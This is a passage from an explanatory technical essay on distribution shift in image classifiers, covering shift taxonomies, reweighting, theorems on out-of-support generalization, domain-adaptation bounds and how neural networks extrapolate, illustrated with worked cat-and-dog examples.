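Most datasets show almost entirely one kind of shift, but the estimates are rough. The estimate of 1.07 for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum and has a margin of error of 0.80. Individual runs on PACS with other networks gave estimates as high as 2.68.

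The results for the ImageNet variants are harder to believe. PACS and ImageNet-R both contain art and cartoons, yet PACS has a diversity shift of 0.81 and ImageNet-R has one of 0.06. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used their own classifier to sort ImageNet-R and found many pictures that did not look as if they could have come from ImageNet. The correlation shift of 0.49 for ImageNet-V2 is also suspicious. The method estimates a density separately for each label, and ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per label, so part of the apparent shift may be noise.

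### Adding a category for rare inputs

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles, Gowal and colleagues divide distribution shifts into three kinds. They describe an image by its attributes, such as the animal, the setting and the time of day, and one attribute is the label. They assume that a given combination of attributes produces the same range of images everywhere, so only the frequencies of the attributes change.

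In a spurious correlation, two attributes are correlated in the training data but not in the test data. In low-data drift, some value of an attribute is much rarer in training than in the test data. Unseen data shift is the extreme case of low-data drift, where a value *v* of attribute *a* never appears in training but does appear in the test data, so *p*train(*a* = *v*) = 0 and *p*test(*a* = *v*) > 0.

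| Change | Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs swap settings | In-support | Correlation shift | Spurious correlation |
| Night photos go from rare to common | In-support | Neither | Low-data drift |
| Night photos appear for the first time | Out-of-support | Diversity shift | Unseen data shift, on one condition |

Neither formula in *OoD-Bench* measures the shift in the middle row. If night photos exist in both datasets and show the same mix of cats and dogs, night belongs to neither *S* nor *T*, however much its frequency changes. Such a change can still do a lot of harm. Suppose ten of the 10,000 reference photos show night scenes, and half the new photos do. The weight for a night photo is defined, but it is 0.5/0.001 = 500, so ten photos carry half the total weight and the effective sample size falls to about 40.

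The bottom row requires training to include at least two other values of the attribute, so that the model has a chance to learn that the attribute doesn't matter. A dataset of only daytime photos meets this condition if the attribute is the hour at which the camera took the photo, but not if the only values are "day" and "night". Wiles and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to classify animals at some times of day and has to work at others.

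An unseen value doesn't always cause errors. In one experiment with simple computer-drawn shapes, Wiles and colleagues trained models to name a shape's colour, then tested them on an unfamiliar shape. Every method scored perfectly. The methods no longer scored perfectly when the task was to name the shape and the colour was unfamiliar.

### Whether the two shifts favour different methods

If these failures are different, a training method that helps with one may not help with the other. Ye and colleagues tested this by comparing 15 specialized methods with ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training data. They used four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset on which it beat ordinary training by more than ordinary training's margin of error, and lost a point for each on which it did worse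 by more than that margin.

Only five methods scored above zero on either group:

| Method | Score under diversity shift | Score under correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

The evidence for this expected pattern is weak. On PACS, SagNet gained a point for scoring 81.6% against ordinary training's 81.5%, because the margin of error for ordinary training rounds to zero. MMD scores +2 under diversity shift even though its average accuracy there is 69.7%, below ordinary training's 70.5%. The advantage of VREx and GroupDRO under correlation shift comes entirely from the coloured digits, on which VREx scored 56% and ordinary training 30%. On the two datasets of real photos, neither method differed clearly from ordinary training.

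Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models, using 19 methods on six datasets, and also found that the best method depended on the shift. Under spurious correlation, CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of an image and leave the rest alone, most consistently did best. It could, for example, give some of the many outdoor dogs an indoor background. Pre-training on ImageNet worked best under low-data drift, while pre-training and simple alterations of the training images worked best under unseen data shift. But the best method also varied between datasets, and they found no way to choose one in advance.

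Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence in a larger study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, which evaluated 26 methods and more than 100,000 models. A method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one. Simple alterations of the training images, such as random colour changes, worked best overall. Methods that target spurious features helped little. Without pre-training, they averaged 64.7% across all the artificial shifts, compared with 62.4% for a standard network and 69.8% for the simple alterations. With pre-training, they did worse than the standard network.

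Jeon and colleagues used a better design for this question than *OoD-Bench* did. They created all the shifts from the same five datasets by choosing which combinations of attributes to include. *OoD-Bench* used different datasets for each kind of shift, so a method may have won because it suited cartoons or coloured digits rather than because it suited diversity or correlation shift. It is therefore doubtful that each failure has its own best algorithm. The argument from weights doesn't depend on that claim, because no choice of algorithm adds night photos to a dataset that has none.

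The two-way classification is still in use. Ye and several of the same colleagues published an extended version, *OoDBench+*, in March 2026. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) adopts the distinction between diversity and correlation shift for tabular data.

### Borderline cases

The cat and dog example is easy to classify because 10% of the animals are in the unusual setting. The table shows what happens as that share shrinks, again with 10,000 reference photos and a shift that reverses the proportions.

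| Share in the unusual setting | Number of such photos | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 1,230 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 102 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 10 | 0.998 |
| 0% | 0 | None | None | 1.00 |

The weight grows with each row until the last, where it is undefined, as it is for night photos. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would classify the shift in that row as out-of-support. It is still pure correlation shift under the formulas of Ye and colleagues, because both datasets contain indoor and outdoor photos. Reweighting depends on whether the reference data include the combination, so the definition based on support is more useful for this purpose.

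Benchmarks for spurious features usually come close to the case in that last row without reaching it. Jeon and colleagues use training data in which 1% of the examples are counterexamples. One of the training sets that Ye and colleagues built from NICO has 400 vehicles and 10 animals on snow, while the test set has 10 vehicles and 90 animals on snow. A model that fails on this test set may have learned that snow means vehicles, or it may have seen too few animals on snow to recognize them well.

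A similar ambiguity arises when the animal and the lighting are both familiar but the combination is new. Suppose the training photos show cats by day and at night, but dogs only by day, and the model is then given a photo of a dog at night. It may call the dog a cat because every night photo in training showed a cat, or it may fail because it hasn't learned what a dog looks like in the dark. Ye and colleagues would call this correlation shift. Wiles and colleagues would call it spurious correlation, because the training photos included every value of each attribute. By Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition, it is out-of-support.

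Reweighting doesn't solve this problem. Any positive weight on the night photos leaves a dataset in which every animal at night is a cat. Only a weight of zero breaks the link between night and cats, and then the model has no night photos to learn from. The model might instead apply what it learned from cats at night to dogs, but Wiles and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which models did not reliably combine familiar properties once the combinations became complex.

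Novelty can also occur in the middle of the data. Dimitriadis and colleagues create diversity shift by cutting a connected region out of the interior of a dataset and testing on it. Training points surround that region, so this would count as interpolation under a convex hull criterion. In their illustration, the removed region only counts as a shift if it is about as wide as the pattern the model has to learn, because the model can fill in smaller gaps from the surrounding points.

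Many real shifts combine several problems. Jeon and colleagues cite iWildCam, a collection of trail-camera photos in which the test photos come from new cameras and some species are much rarer than others. In their controlled experiments, combining shifts usually lowered accuracy further. The exception was spurious correlation, which was the hardest shift by itself, and adding unseen values to it barely lowered accuracy.

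This doesn't necessarily mean that novelty is harmless once a spurious feature is present. Every combination of attributes is equally common in the test data, so with three shapes and three colours, a model that identifies shapes by colour alone is right only one time in three, the same as guessing. A second shift can't lower its accuracy much further. The ranking also depends on the strength of the correlation. With 10% counterexamples instead of 1%, spurious correlation might not have ranked as the hardest shift.

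### Is sensitivity to lighting a shortcut too?

One could reasonably object to separating the two failures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) uses "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. A cat detector that looks for orange fur fits this description, because orange fur predicts "cat" by day but is useless in a grey infrared picture. That also makes orange fur a spurious feature. On this view, the model fails at night because it learned a shortcut, just as it does when it looks for lawns.

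The research literature partly supports this distinction. *OoD-Bench* first groups both kinds of feature together as features that don't determine the label, then divides them by whether they occur in both datasets. Wiles and colleagues mention a hypothesis from Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) that spurious correlation may be the underlying reason models do badly on unseen data.

One difference is that a lawn in the reversed photos misleads the model, whereas orange fur is missing from the night photos. A misleading feature can push accuracy far below chance, as with the 10% score for the model that uses only the setting. If a missing feature makes the model call every animal a dog, it still gets half of them right when cats and dogs are equally common. A score well below 50% on such a test therefore suggests a misleading feature. A score near 50% could have either cause, because a model that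 relies on the setting would also score 50% if the new photos had cats and dogs equally often in each place.

In practice, the two failures call for different data. Suppose the team's photos were all taken in daytime, with 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. If the team adds night photos with the same proportions, the model can learn to recognize animals in the dark but will still treat lawns as evidence of dogs. Adding day photos of indoor dogs and outdoor cats fixes the reliance on lawns, but the model will still have no night photos to learn from. If the model is pre-trained, a very small number of these day photos can be enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a more robust classifier of hair colour by fine-tuning on 64 carefully balanced examples than by fine-tuning on all of CelebA.

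This reply doesn't work for the team that has photographed cats at night but never dogs. That team needs photos of dogs at night, which would both break the link between darkness and cats and show the model what a dog looks like in the dark.

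## Why does training leave behaviour on new inputs open?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that, for one simple kind of model, neither taking more daytime photos nor training for longer would fix errors at night. Part of such a model affects its answers only on unfamiliar inputs, and training on familiar inputs never changes that part.

The model is logistic regression. It receives each photo as a list of numbers *x* and has a list of weights *w* of the same length. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a score, *w*·*x*. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The model's probability that the photo shows a cat is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

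Let the label *y* be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Training uses gradient descent to look for the weights that minimize the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + e^(−*y*(*w*·*x*))) over the training photos. It starts from some initial weights and repeatedly computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

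### An example with two features

Suppose the model receives only two numbers per photo. The first, *x*₁, is 1 if the animal has pointed ears and −1 if it has floppy ones. The second, *x*₂, measures how far the lighting differs from daylight, so it is 0 in every training photo. The training set has four photos at (1, 0), three of which show cats, and four at (−1, 0), three of which show dogs.

Six photos fit the rule that pointed ears mean "cat", and two break it. The loss is therefore

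*L* = 6 log(1 + e^(−*w*₁)) + 2 log(1 + e^(*w*₁)).

Its slope with respect to *w*₁ is 8/(1 + e^(−*w*₁)) − 6. This is zero when 1/(1 + e^(−*w*₁)) equals 3/4, which gives *w*₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The trained model then assigns a 75% probability of "cat" to a photo with pointed ears, matching the training photos. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.5, *w*₁ moves to 1.000, 1.076, 1.093 and 1.097 in the first four steps.

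The second weight, *w*₂, doesn't appear in the loss at all, because every photo multiplies it by zero. Its slope is always 0, so it stays wherever it started. Here are the scores of two trained models, one that started with *w*₂ = 0 and one that started with *w*₂ = −1:

| Photo | Input | Score if *w*₂ started at 0 | Score if *w*₂ started at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, pointed ears | (1, 0) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
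| Day, floppy ears | (−1, 0) | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Night, pointed ears | (1, 2) | 1.10 | −0.90 |
| Night, floppy ears | (−1, 2) | −1.10 | −3.10 |

Suppose the photo at (1, 2) shows a cat. The first model classifies it correctly, while the second gives "dog" a 71% probability. The team could not have found this error by testing on daytime photos, because the two models give identical outputs on all of them.

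If the team draws the starting value of *w*₂ at random from a standard bell curve, the trained model gets this photo wrong whenever the draw is below −0.55, which happens about 29% of the time. For a much darker photo at (1, 10), the threshold is −0.11 and the chance of a wrong answer rises to 46%. That chance approaches 50% as the lighting gets further from daylight.

Starting at zero means assuming that darkness is unrelated to which animal is in the picture, so it isn't a neutral choice. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, the garden's night visitors were mostly cats. The daytime photos contain no evidence either way.

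### The general result

The same argument works with any number of features. Each training photo contributes

−*y* *x* / (1 + e^(*y*(*w*·*x*)))

to the gradient. This is the photo's own list of numbers, *x*, multiplied by a single number. The whole gradient is therefore a sum of multiples of training inputs. The set of all such sums is the subspace that the training inputs span. In the example, it is the line on which *x*₂ = 0.

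Since every gradient lies in this subspace, gradient descent can only move the weights within it. Any part of the starting weights at right angles to the subspace stays as it was. That part also has no effect on the training scores, so it can't influence how the rest of the weights move. Within the subspace, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and gradient descent reaches it if the steps are small enough. So

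final weights = (a part that the data determine) + (the part of the starting weights orthogonal to the subspace).

For the second model in the table, this is (1.10, 0) + (0, −1).

In this formula, pre-training changes only the starting weights, so it can change the model's answers outside the subspace but not inside it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore expected pre-training to help with out-of-support shifts but not with in-support ones, such as the reversal of indoor cats and outdoor dogs.

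### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires the loss to have a minimum. Suppose all four animals with pointed ears had been cats and all four with floppy ears had been dogs. The loss would then be 8 log(1 + e^(−*w*₁)), which has no minimum because it keeps falling as *w*₁ grows. The second weight would still never change, but the first would eventually outweigh it. With *w*₂ = −1, the night photo at (1, 2) scores *w*₁ − 2, which becomes positive after two steps of size 0.5. Longer training therefore helps in this case, but *w*₁ grows more and more slowly. For a photo at (1, 20) to get a positive score, *w*₁ must exceed 20, which would take about 120 million steps. This exception matters because large networks often fit their training data perfectly.

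The proof also covers only plain gradient descent. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would pull *w*₂ towards zero. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can take the weights out of the subspace. For example, if every gradient is a multiple of (3, 1), Adam's first step goes in the direction (1, 1).

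A bigger gap is that the theorem's subspace is far larger than the support, the set of inputs that the reference distribution can reasonably produce. In the example, the subspace includes (50, 0), where the score is 55, even though no animal has ears fifty times as pointed as normal. The training data determine the model's answer there, but the answer can still be wrong. If the features are raw pixel brightnesses, the subspace also contains every training photo dimmed to near-darkness, as the convex hull did once it included a black frame. Dimming a photo this way never changes the sign of its score.

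An ordinary new daytime photo can also fall outside the subspace, just as it usually falls outside the convex hull, because a photo contains so many numbers. Ten thousand training photos span at most 10,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of a 224-by-224 colour photo. The theorem is most informative when the features are meaningful, like ears and lighting. For real photos, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it as a source of intuition, which they test by experiment.

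### Would a better learner help?

Logistic regression is a very simple method, so a more sophisticated one might succeed at night. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, examine what any learning method could achieve. They assume a set of candidate rules, each of which assigns one of two labels to every possible input. One of the rules is true, and the labels contain no errors. The learner is trained on a random sample from the reference distribution and tested on the shifted one.

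Their first result is encouraging. If there are finitely many rules and the reference distribution gives every input some chance of appearing, then one sample size is enough, whichever rule is true. To see why, take any two rules and consider the inputs on which they disagree. A single labelled photo from that set eliminates at least one of them. Let α be the smallest probability, under the reference distribution, of any of these disagreement sets. With *M* rules and *n* photos, the chance that the sample misses at least one set is at most

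*M*(*M* − 1)(1 − α)^*n*.

With three rules and α = 0.001, the expression falls below 0.05 after about 4,800 photos. If α is one in a million, that takes about 4.8 million photos. If α is zero, the expression stays at 6 however many photos the team collects.

The second result concerns that last case. Suppose there are at least three rules and any input can appear in the test. Yang and colleagues prove that there is then a reference distribution under which, for every learner and every sample size, the learner's error on some true rule exceeds a fixed level at least half the time.

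The proof uses two rules that agree on all the training data. One is "pointed ears mean cat", and the other is the same by day but reversed at night. If all the training photos were taken by day, the learner receives the same photos and labels whichever rule is true, so it must produce the same model. Any answer that model gives on a night photo is wrong under one of the rules. If half the test photos show night scenes, the model's error rates under the two rules add up to at least 50%, so at least one of them is 25% or more.

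The theorem requires three rules because two might disagree on every input. With three rules and only two labels, at least two rules must agree on each input. So some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs, and the reference distribution can consist entirely of those inputs.

A model can still work under some out-of-support shifts. Daytime photos may be enough if the team has good reason to exclude a rule that reverses at night from the candidates. Yang and colleagues argue that a guarantee requires specifying how the observed inputs relate to the unobserved ones, as well as which rules are possible.

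They cite a case from Chen and colleagues (2025) in which that relation is strong enough. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps track of its progress by switching between a fixed number of internal states. If the true rule is an automaton with at most *q* states, its answers on all strings of up to 2*q* − 2 symbols determine its answers on strings of every length. A learner that has seen the answers for every string of up to eight symbols can therefore, in principle, extrapolate to a string of a million symbols, provided it correctly assumes that the rule is an automaton with at most five states. The guarantee also depends on seeing the short strings first. Yang and colleagues show that, for any set of more than two rules, some order of presenting the inputs delays identification of the true rule for an arbitrarily long time.

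### What the assumption of sparsity buys

People do expect a cat detector to survive many harmless changes. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, try to explain when that expectation is justified. They start with a quantity that measures how much more common a rare failure can become after a shift:

ρ(ε) = the lowest value of *P*(*E*)/*Q*(*E*) over all events *E* with *Q*(*E*) ≥ ε.

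Here *P* is the reference distribution, *Q* is the shifted one, and an event is any set of inputs. This quantity is a worst-case version of the density ratio, taken only over sets of inputs large enough to matter.

When night photos go from ten in 10,000 to half of the total, as in the earlier example, the ratio ρ for "night" is 1/500, the reciprocal of the weight each night photo needed. A model that fails on every night photo is wrong on half of the new photos but on only one in a thousand reference photos, so the team needs a large sample to catch the failure. Aaronson and colleagues prove a bound in which the required number of photos grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ, which is 500 here. If the reference set has no night photos, ρ is zero and the bound no longer applies. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction rules out most of the shifts people care about in practice.

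They therefore add an assumption of sparsity, which means that the true rule depends on only *k* of the *n* features, where *k* is small. The learner also considers only rules of this kind. Suppose it finds one that fits all the training labels. With high probability, its error is at most ε on any shifted distribution that matches the reference distribution on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use. All the other features can change in any way at all. The number of training photos needed is about

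(*d* + *k* log *n*)/ε,

multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor. The term *d* measures how flexible the rules are once the features have been chosen, and *k* log *n* is the cost of not knowing which features matter. That cost is low, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

The rule about pointed ears uses one feature, whereas the version that reverses at night also uses the lighting. A learner that considers only one-feature rules can't choose the reversing version, so daytime photos are enough for it to learn a rule that also works at night. This holds only if pointed ears are as common at night as by day and the camera can still pick them out, because darkness that blurs the ears changes the feature itself.

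If the learner may use two features, both rules fit the daytime photos. The theorem still applies to each, but for the reversing rule it covers only new photos with the same lighting as the old ones. So the theorem alone doesn't justify preferring the sensible rule. That preference comes from Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well.

Which rule is simpler depends on the choice of features. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1946 with the word "grue". In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, it means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. We can do the same with the cats by replacing the ear feature with one that equals the ear shape by day and its opposite at night. The rule that reverses at night then needs only this new feature, while the sensible rule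 needs both it and the time of day.

Aaronson and colleagues respond by assuming that the world comes divided into particular features, such as sights and sounds. They also prove a version of their result in which the rules depend on a few directions in the input space rather than on particular features, so rotating the coordinates makes no difference. This version doesn't remove Goodman's problem, because reversing a feature only at night is not a rotation.

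The guarantee is also much weaker when no rule fits the labels perfectly. Even if the relevant features match exactly, the bound on the error becomes opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest error that any rule achieves on the reference distribution and λ is the lowest sum of errors that a single rule achieves across the two distributions. In the eight-photo example, opt is 25%. If ears predict the animal equally well at night, λ is 25% + 25% = 50%. The bound is then at least 75%, which is worse than random guessing, although the model with *w*₂ = 0 is wrong on only 25% of night photos.

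### The classic bound for a change of domain

An older and widely used bound appears in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). In the form that Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, write it, it is

shifted error ≤ reference error + ½*d* + λ.

The quantity ½*d* is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often two rules disagree under the reference distribution and how often they disagree under the shifted one. A team can estimate it from unlabelled photos. The last term, λ, is the same as before. Estimating λ requires labels from both distributions, and the theory assumes that some rule does well on both.

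In the two-feature example, the rules with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) agree on every daytime photo because *x*₂ is zero. On the night photos at (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the first rule always answers "cat" and the second always answers "dog". The rules disagree on 0% of daytime photos and 100% of night photos, so ½*d* is 1. The bound is 25% + 100% + 50% = 175%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

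The bound is the same for both trained models in the table above. If the two kinds of ears are equally common at night, the model with *w*₂ = 0 is wrong on 25% of the night photos, while the model with *w*₂ = −1 classifies every animal as a dog and is wrong on 50%.

Disjoint supports don't always have this effect. If the class contains only rules that ignore lighting, any two of them disagree equally often by day and at night, so ½*d* is zero and the bound falls to 75%. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a simpler version that instead uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. This distance equals 1 whenever the supports are disjoint, whatever the class of rules, so the simpler version is always uninformative for a change from all day to all night.

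An uninformative bound is weak evidence that a model will fail. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of training photos in which the top-left pixel is always red. If that pixel is yellow in the new photos, the bound can be useless, but nobody seriously expects the classifier to start confusing cats with dogs.

### From linear models to deep networks

The impossibility argument applies to every learner, including deep networks. A network trained on daytime photos receives the same data whether or not the true rule reverses at night. Theorem 4.1 applies to deep networks only in part.

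*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies a two-layer network whose training inputs lie in a subspace. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. The second layer combines these outputs. Training changes only the first layer. As in logistic regression, each unit's gradient is a sum of multiples of training inputs, so the part of its weights orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

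The rest of the theorem no longer holds. The loss doesn't have to be bowl-shaped in the weights, so training from different starting weights can give different answers even on familiar inputs. An unfamiliar feature can also switch units on or off, changing how the network uses familiar features, so its effect is no longer just a fixed amount added to the score.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) analyses a model that first computes features from the input and then combines them in a final layer. It shows that fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data, but that the model's error along other directions can still be high.

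A two-layer model shows how this happens. Its score is *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), with starting values *v* = 0, *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = −1, so every score is zero at first. We then train all three numbers on the eight daytime photos, using very small steps. The product *v**b*₁ has to reach 1.10, as before, and it gets there when *v* is 0.84 and *b*₁ is 1.31. *b*₂ stays at −1 because *x*₂ is zero in every daytime photo.

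The model's overall weight on lighting, *v**b*₂, has gone from 0 to −0.84. The night photo of the cat now scores 1.10 − 1.68 = −0.58, so the model classifies it as a dog. In logistic regression, a weight of zero on lighting would have stayed at zero, and the photo would have been classified correctly. Here, training on daytime photos alone changed how the model responds to darkness, although none of those photos contained any information about darkness.

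## What do models do with inputs unlike their training data?

Training on daytime photos doesn't determine how a network will respond to darkness, but trained networks still tend to respond to unfamiliar inputs in recognizable ways. When small networks are fitted to a curve, their predictions usually continue in a straight line beyond the training data. Image classifiers often move towards one fixed answer as images become less like those they were trained on. In weather forecasting and programming, researchers have also withheld certain kinds of data from training and then tested models on them.

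### Straight lines beyond the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. A unit's output, plotted against a single input, is a line with one bend. A layer of these units adds up many bent lines, so the network's output is a chain of straight segments that continues as a straight line after the last bend.

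Four units are enough for a rough copy of *x*² on the range from −1 to 1:

*f*(*x*) = ½ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) + ½ReLU(−*x*) + ReLU(−*x* − ½).

This network equals *x*² at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, and between those points it differs from *x*² by at most 1/16. To the right of ½, its slope stays at 1.5. The last column of the table shows a network with so many units that it fits *x*² perfectly inside the range. Past the edge, it continues with a slope of 2, the slope it reached there.

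| *x* | *x*² | Four units | Perfect fit inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.5 | 19 |

More data between −1 and 1 can improve the network from the third column to the fourth, but no further.

Xu and colleagues show that gradient descent leaves few bends in a network's output outside the training range, even though the training data doesn't rule them out. We can see roughly why by following a straight path from the origin in direction *v*. A unit with weights *w* and a constant term (its bias) *b* bends at distance *t* = −*b*/(*w*·*v*). A large *t* requires *w* to be almost at right angles to *v*, and the share of units like this shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. In their theorem, the slope approaches its final value at the same rate, coming within ε of it at a distance proportional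 to 1/ε.

The proof covers only infinitely wide two-layer networks that learn in tiny steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs began to follow a straight line almost immediately beyond the training data. Fitting a line to the outputs there always gave an *R*² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect fit.

These networks therefore extrapolate badly when the true function is curved. Xu and colleagues confirmed this for quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. The networks extrapolated well on linear functions and, with suitable training settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along any straight line from the origin.

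### When extrapolation succeeds

A network can extrapolate even a linear function incorrectly if the training data cover too few directions. Suppose a network with two units, *a* ReLU(*x*) − *b* ReLU(−*x*), is trained to fit *y* = 2*x* using only positive values of *x*. Training sets *a* to 2. The second unit outputs zero on every training input, so *b* never changes. If *b* started at −1, the network gives 3 at *x* = −3, where the right answer is −6. Linear regression would get this right because it uses the same weight for positive and negative *x*.

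Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the networks in their theorem learn a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, errors outside the training range were much larger. The eight daytime photos had the same gap because their lighting feature was always zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious features may do harm in the same way. If a photo collection shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of animal and background are missing, so the data don't cover all directions.

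A network can also extrapolate well if its units compute the same kind of function it has to learn. Networks with hyperbolic tangent units extrapolated that function well when the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other functions well. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratics well with two layers but failed with four, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

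The same idea can carry a network over to larger problems. To find shortest routes on a map of connected points, a standard algorithm repeatedly applies the rule

distance(*v*) = the smallest value of distance(*u*) + length(*u*, *v*) over all neighbours *u* of *v*.

A graph neural network computes a value for each point from the values of its neighbours. If it adds up the neighbours' values, it has to learn to approximate the minimum from examples, and the approximation can fail on larger maps. If the designers build the minimum in, the network only has to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed along these lines worked on graphs with sizes and edge lengths that weren't in the training data. However, the designers have to know the form of the answer in advance, and nobody can write down such a formula for recognizing a cat.

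### Drift towards a constant

Image classifiers often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report that as inputs get further from the training data, a network's outputs tend to approach the best answer it could give without looking at the input at all. They call this answer the optimal constant solution. With *N* training labels *y*ᵢ and a loss function *L*, it is the constant *f* that minimizes

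(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ).

For a classifier, this constant is the mix of labels in the training data. If 80% of the training photos show dogs and the rest show cats, the constant is "80% dog, 20% cat". For a model trained to predict a number by minimizing squared error, it is the average label.

The researchers trained networks on eight datasets: small photos, ImageNet, household objects, skin lesions, faces, two collections where the test images show new subtypes of familiar classes, and Amazon reviews. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data and recorded the average probability the classifier gave to the correct source. A score of 0.5 means the two sets look alike, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. The networks' outputs came closer to the constant as the score rose. This held for three loss functions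 and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

The pattern is broad, but two details of the method weaken the evidence for it. First, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, the score can also be high for an in-support shift, since a test set made up entirely of one familiar kind of photo is easy to distinguish from the training data. Second, for the Amazon data, they kept only misclassified reviews from new users. This selection alone could move the average output towards the constant, because models are usually less confident when they are wrong.

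In their explanation, each layer multiplies a list of features by its weights and adds biases. After training, the weights respond strongly only to the few directions that familiar inputs use. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication returns smaller numbers, which shrink further from layer to layer. By the end, the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. The researchers measured this shrinkage in networks given rotated digits and noisy photos, and found the same trends in a network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and other renditions. When they replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the optimal constant.

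Suppose the last layer of a cat-or-dog classifier adds a bias of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 to the contribution from the features, and the features of a clear daytime cat photo contribute 5.

| Strength of the features | Score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.61 | 97% |
| 50% | 1.11 | 75% |
| 10% | −0.89 | 29% |
| 0% | −1.39 | 20% |

As the features fade, the classifier's confidence in "cat" falls, which is reasonable. But it keeps falling past 50%, until the classifier outputs "dog" with 80% confidence.

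Changing the training target can make the fallback safer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is less than the 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to the constant abstains. On four datasets, these networks abstained more often as the images became less like the training data, and their lead in reward over standard classifiers, which almost never abstained, grew.

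Outputs don't always drift towards the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered the pixels of handwritten digits to cause errors, the outputs moved away from it because the alterations made the features larger. In another test, networks estimated people's ages from photos. Their estimates drifted towards the constant when the photos were blurred, but rose instead as more scattered pixels were corrupted. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

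### How the two patterns fit together

The same network can produce both a straight line and a constant, because a constant is a line with a slope of zero. The slope depends on the direction in which the input leaves the training data. Suppose the score is 3*x*₁ − 1.39, where *x*₁ measures how clearly the photo shows pointed ears and lighting has a weight of zero. Making the ears more pointed raises the score without limit, as Xu and colleagues would predict. Dimming the lights doesn't directly change the score, but if darkness also hides the ears, *x*₁ falls to zero and the score falls to the bias, −1.39.

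The ages fit this account. If the suspicion about wrinkles is right, corrupting the pixels moved the photos further along a direction the network already used, so its output kept changing.

Drift to a constant therefore depends on small weights in the unfamiliar directions. Training doesn't guarantee small weights, since the lighting weight in the eight-photo example kept whatever value it started with. Weight decay would shrink it, but Kang and colleagues saw the drift on three datasets where they used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. They prove, for a simplified type of deep network, that training favours solutions in which each layer responds to very few directions. They don't claim to be able to predict which shifts will produce the drift.

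### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

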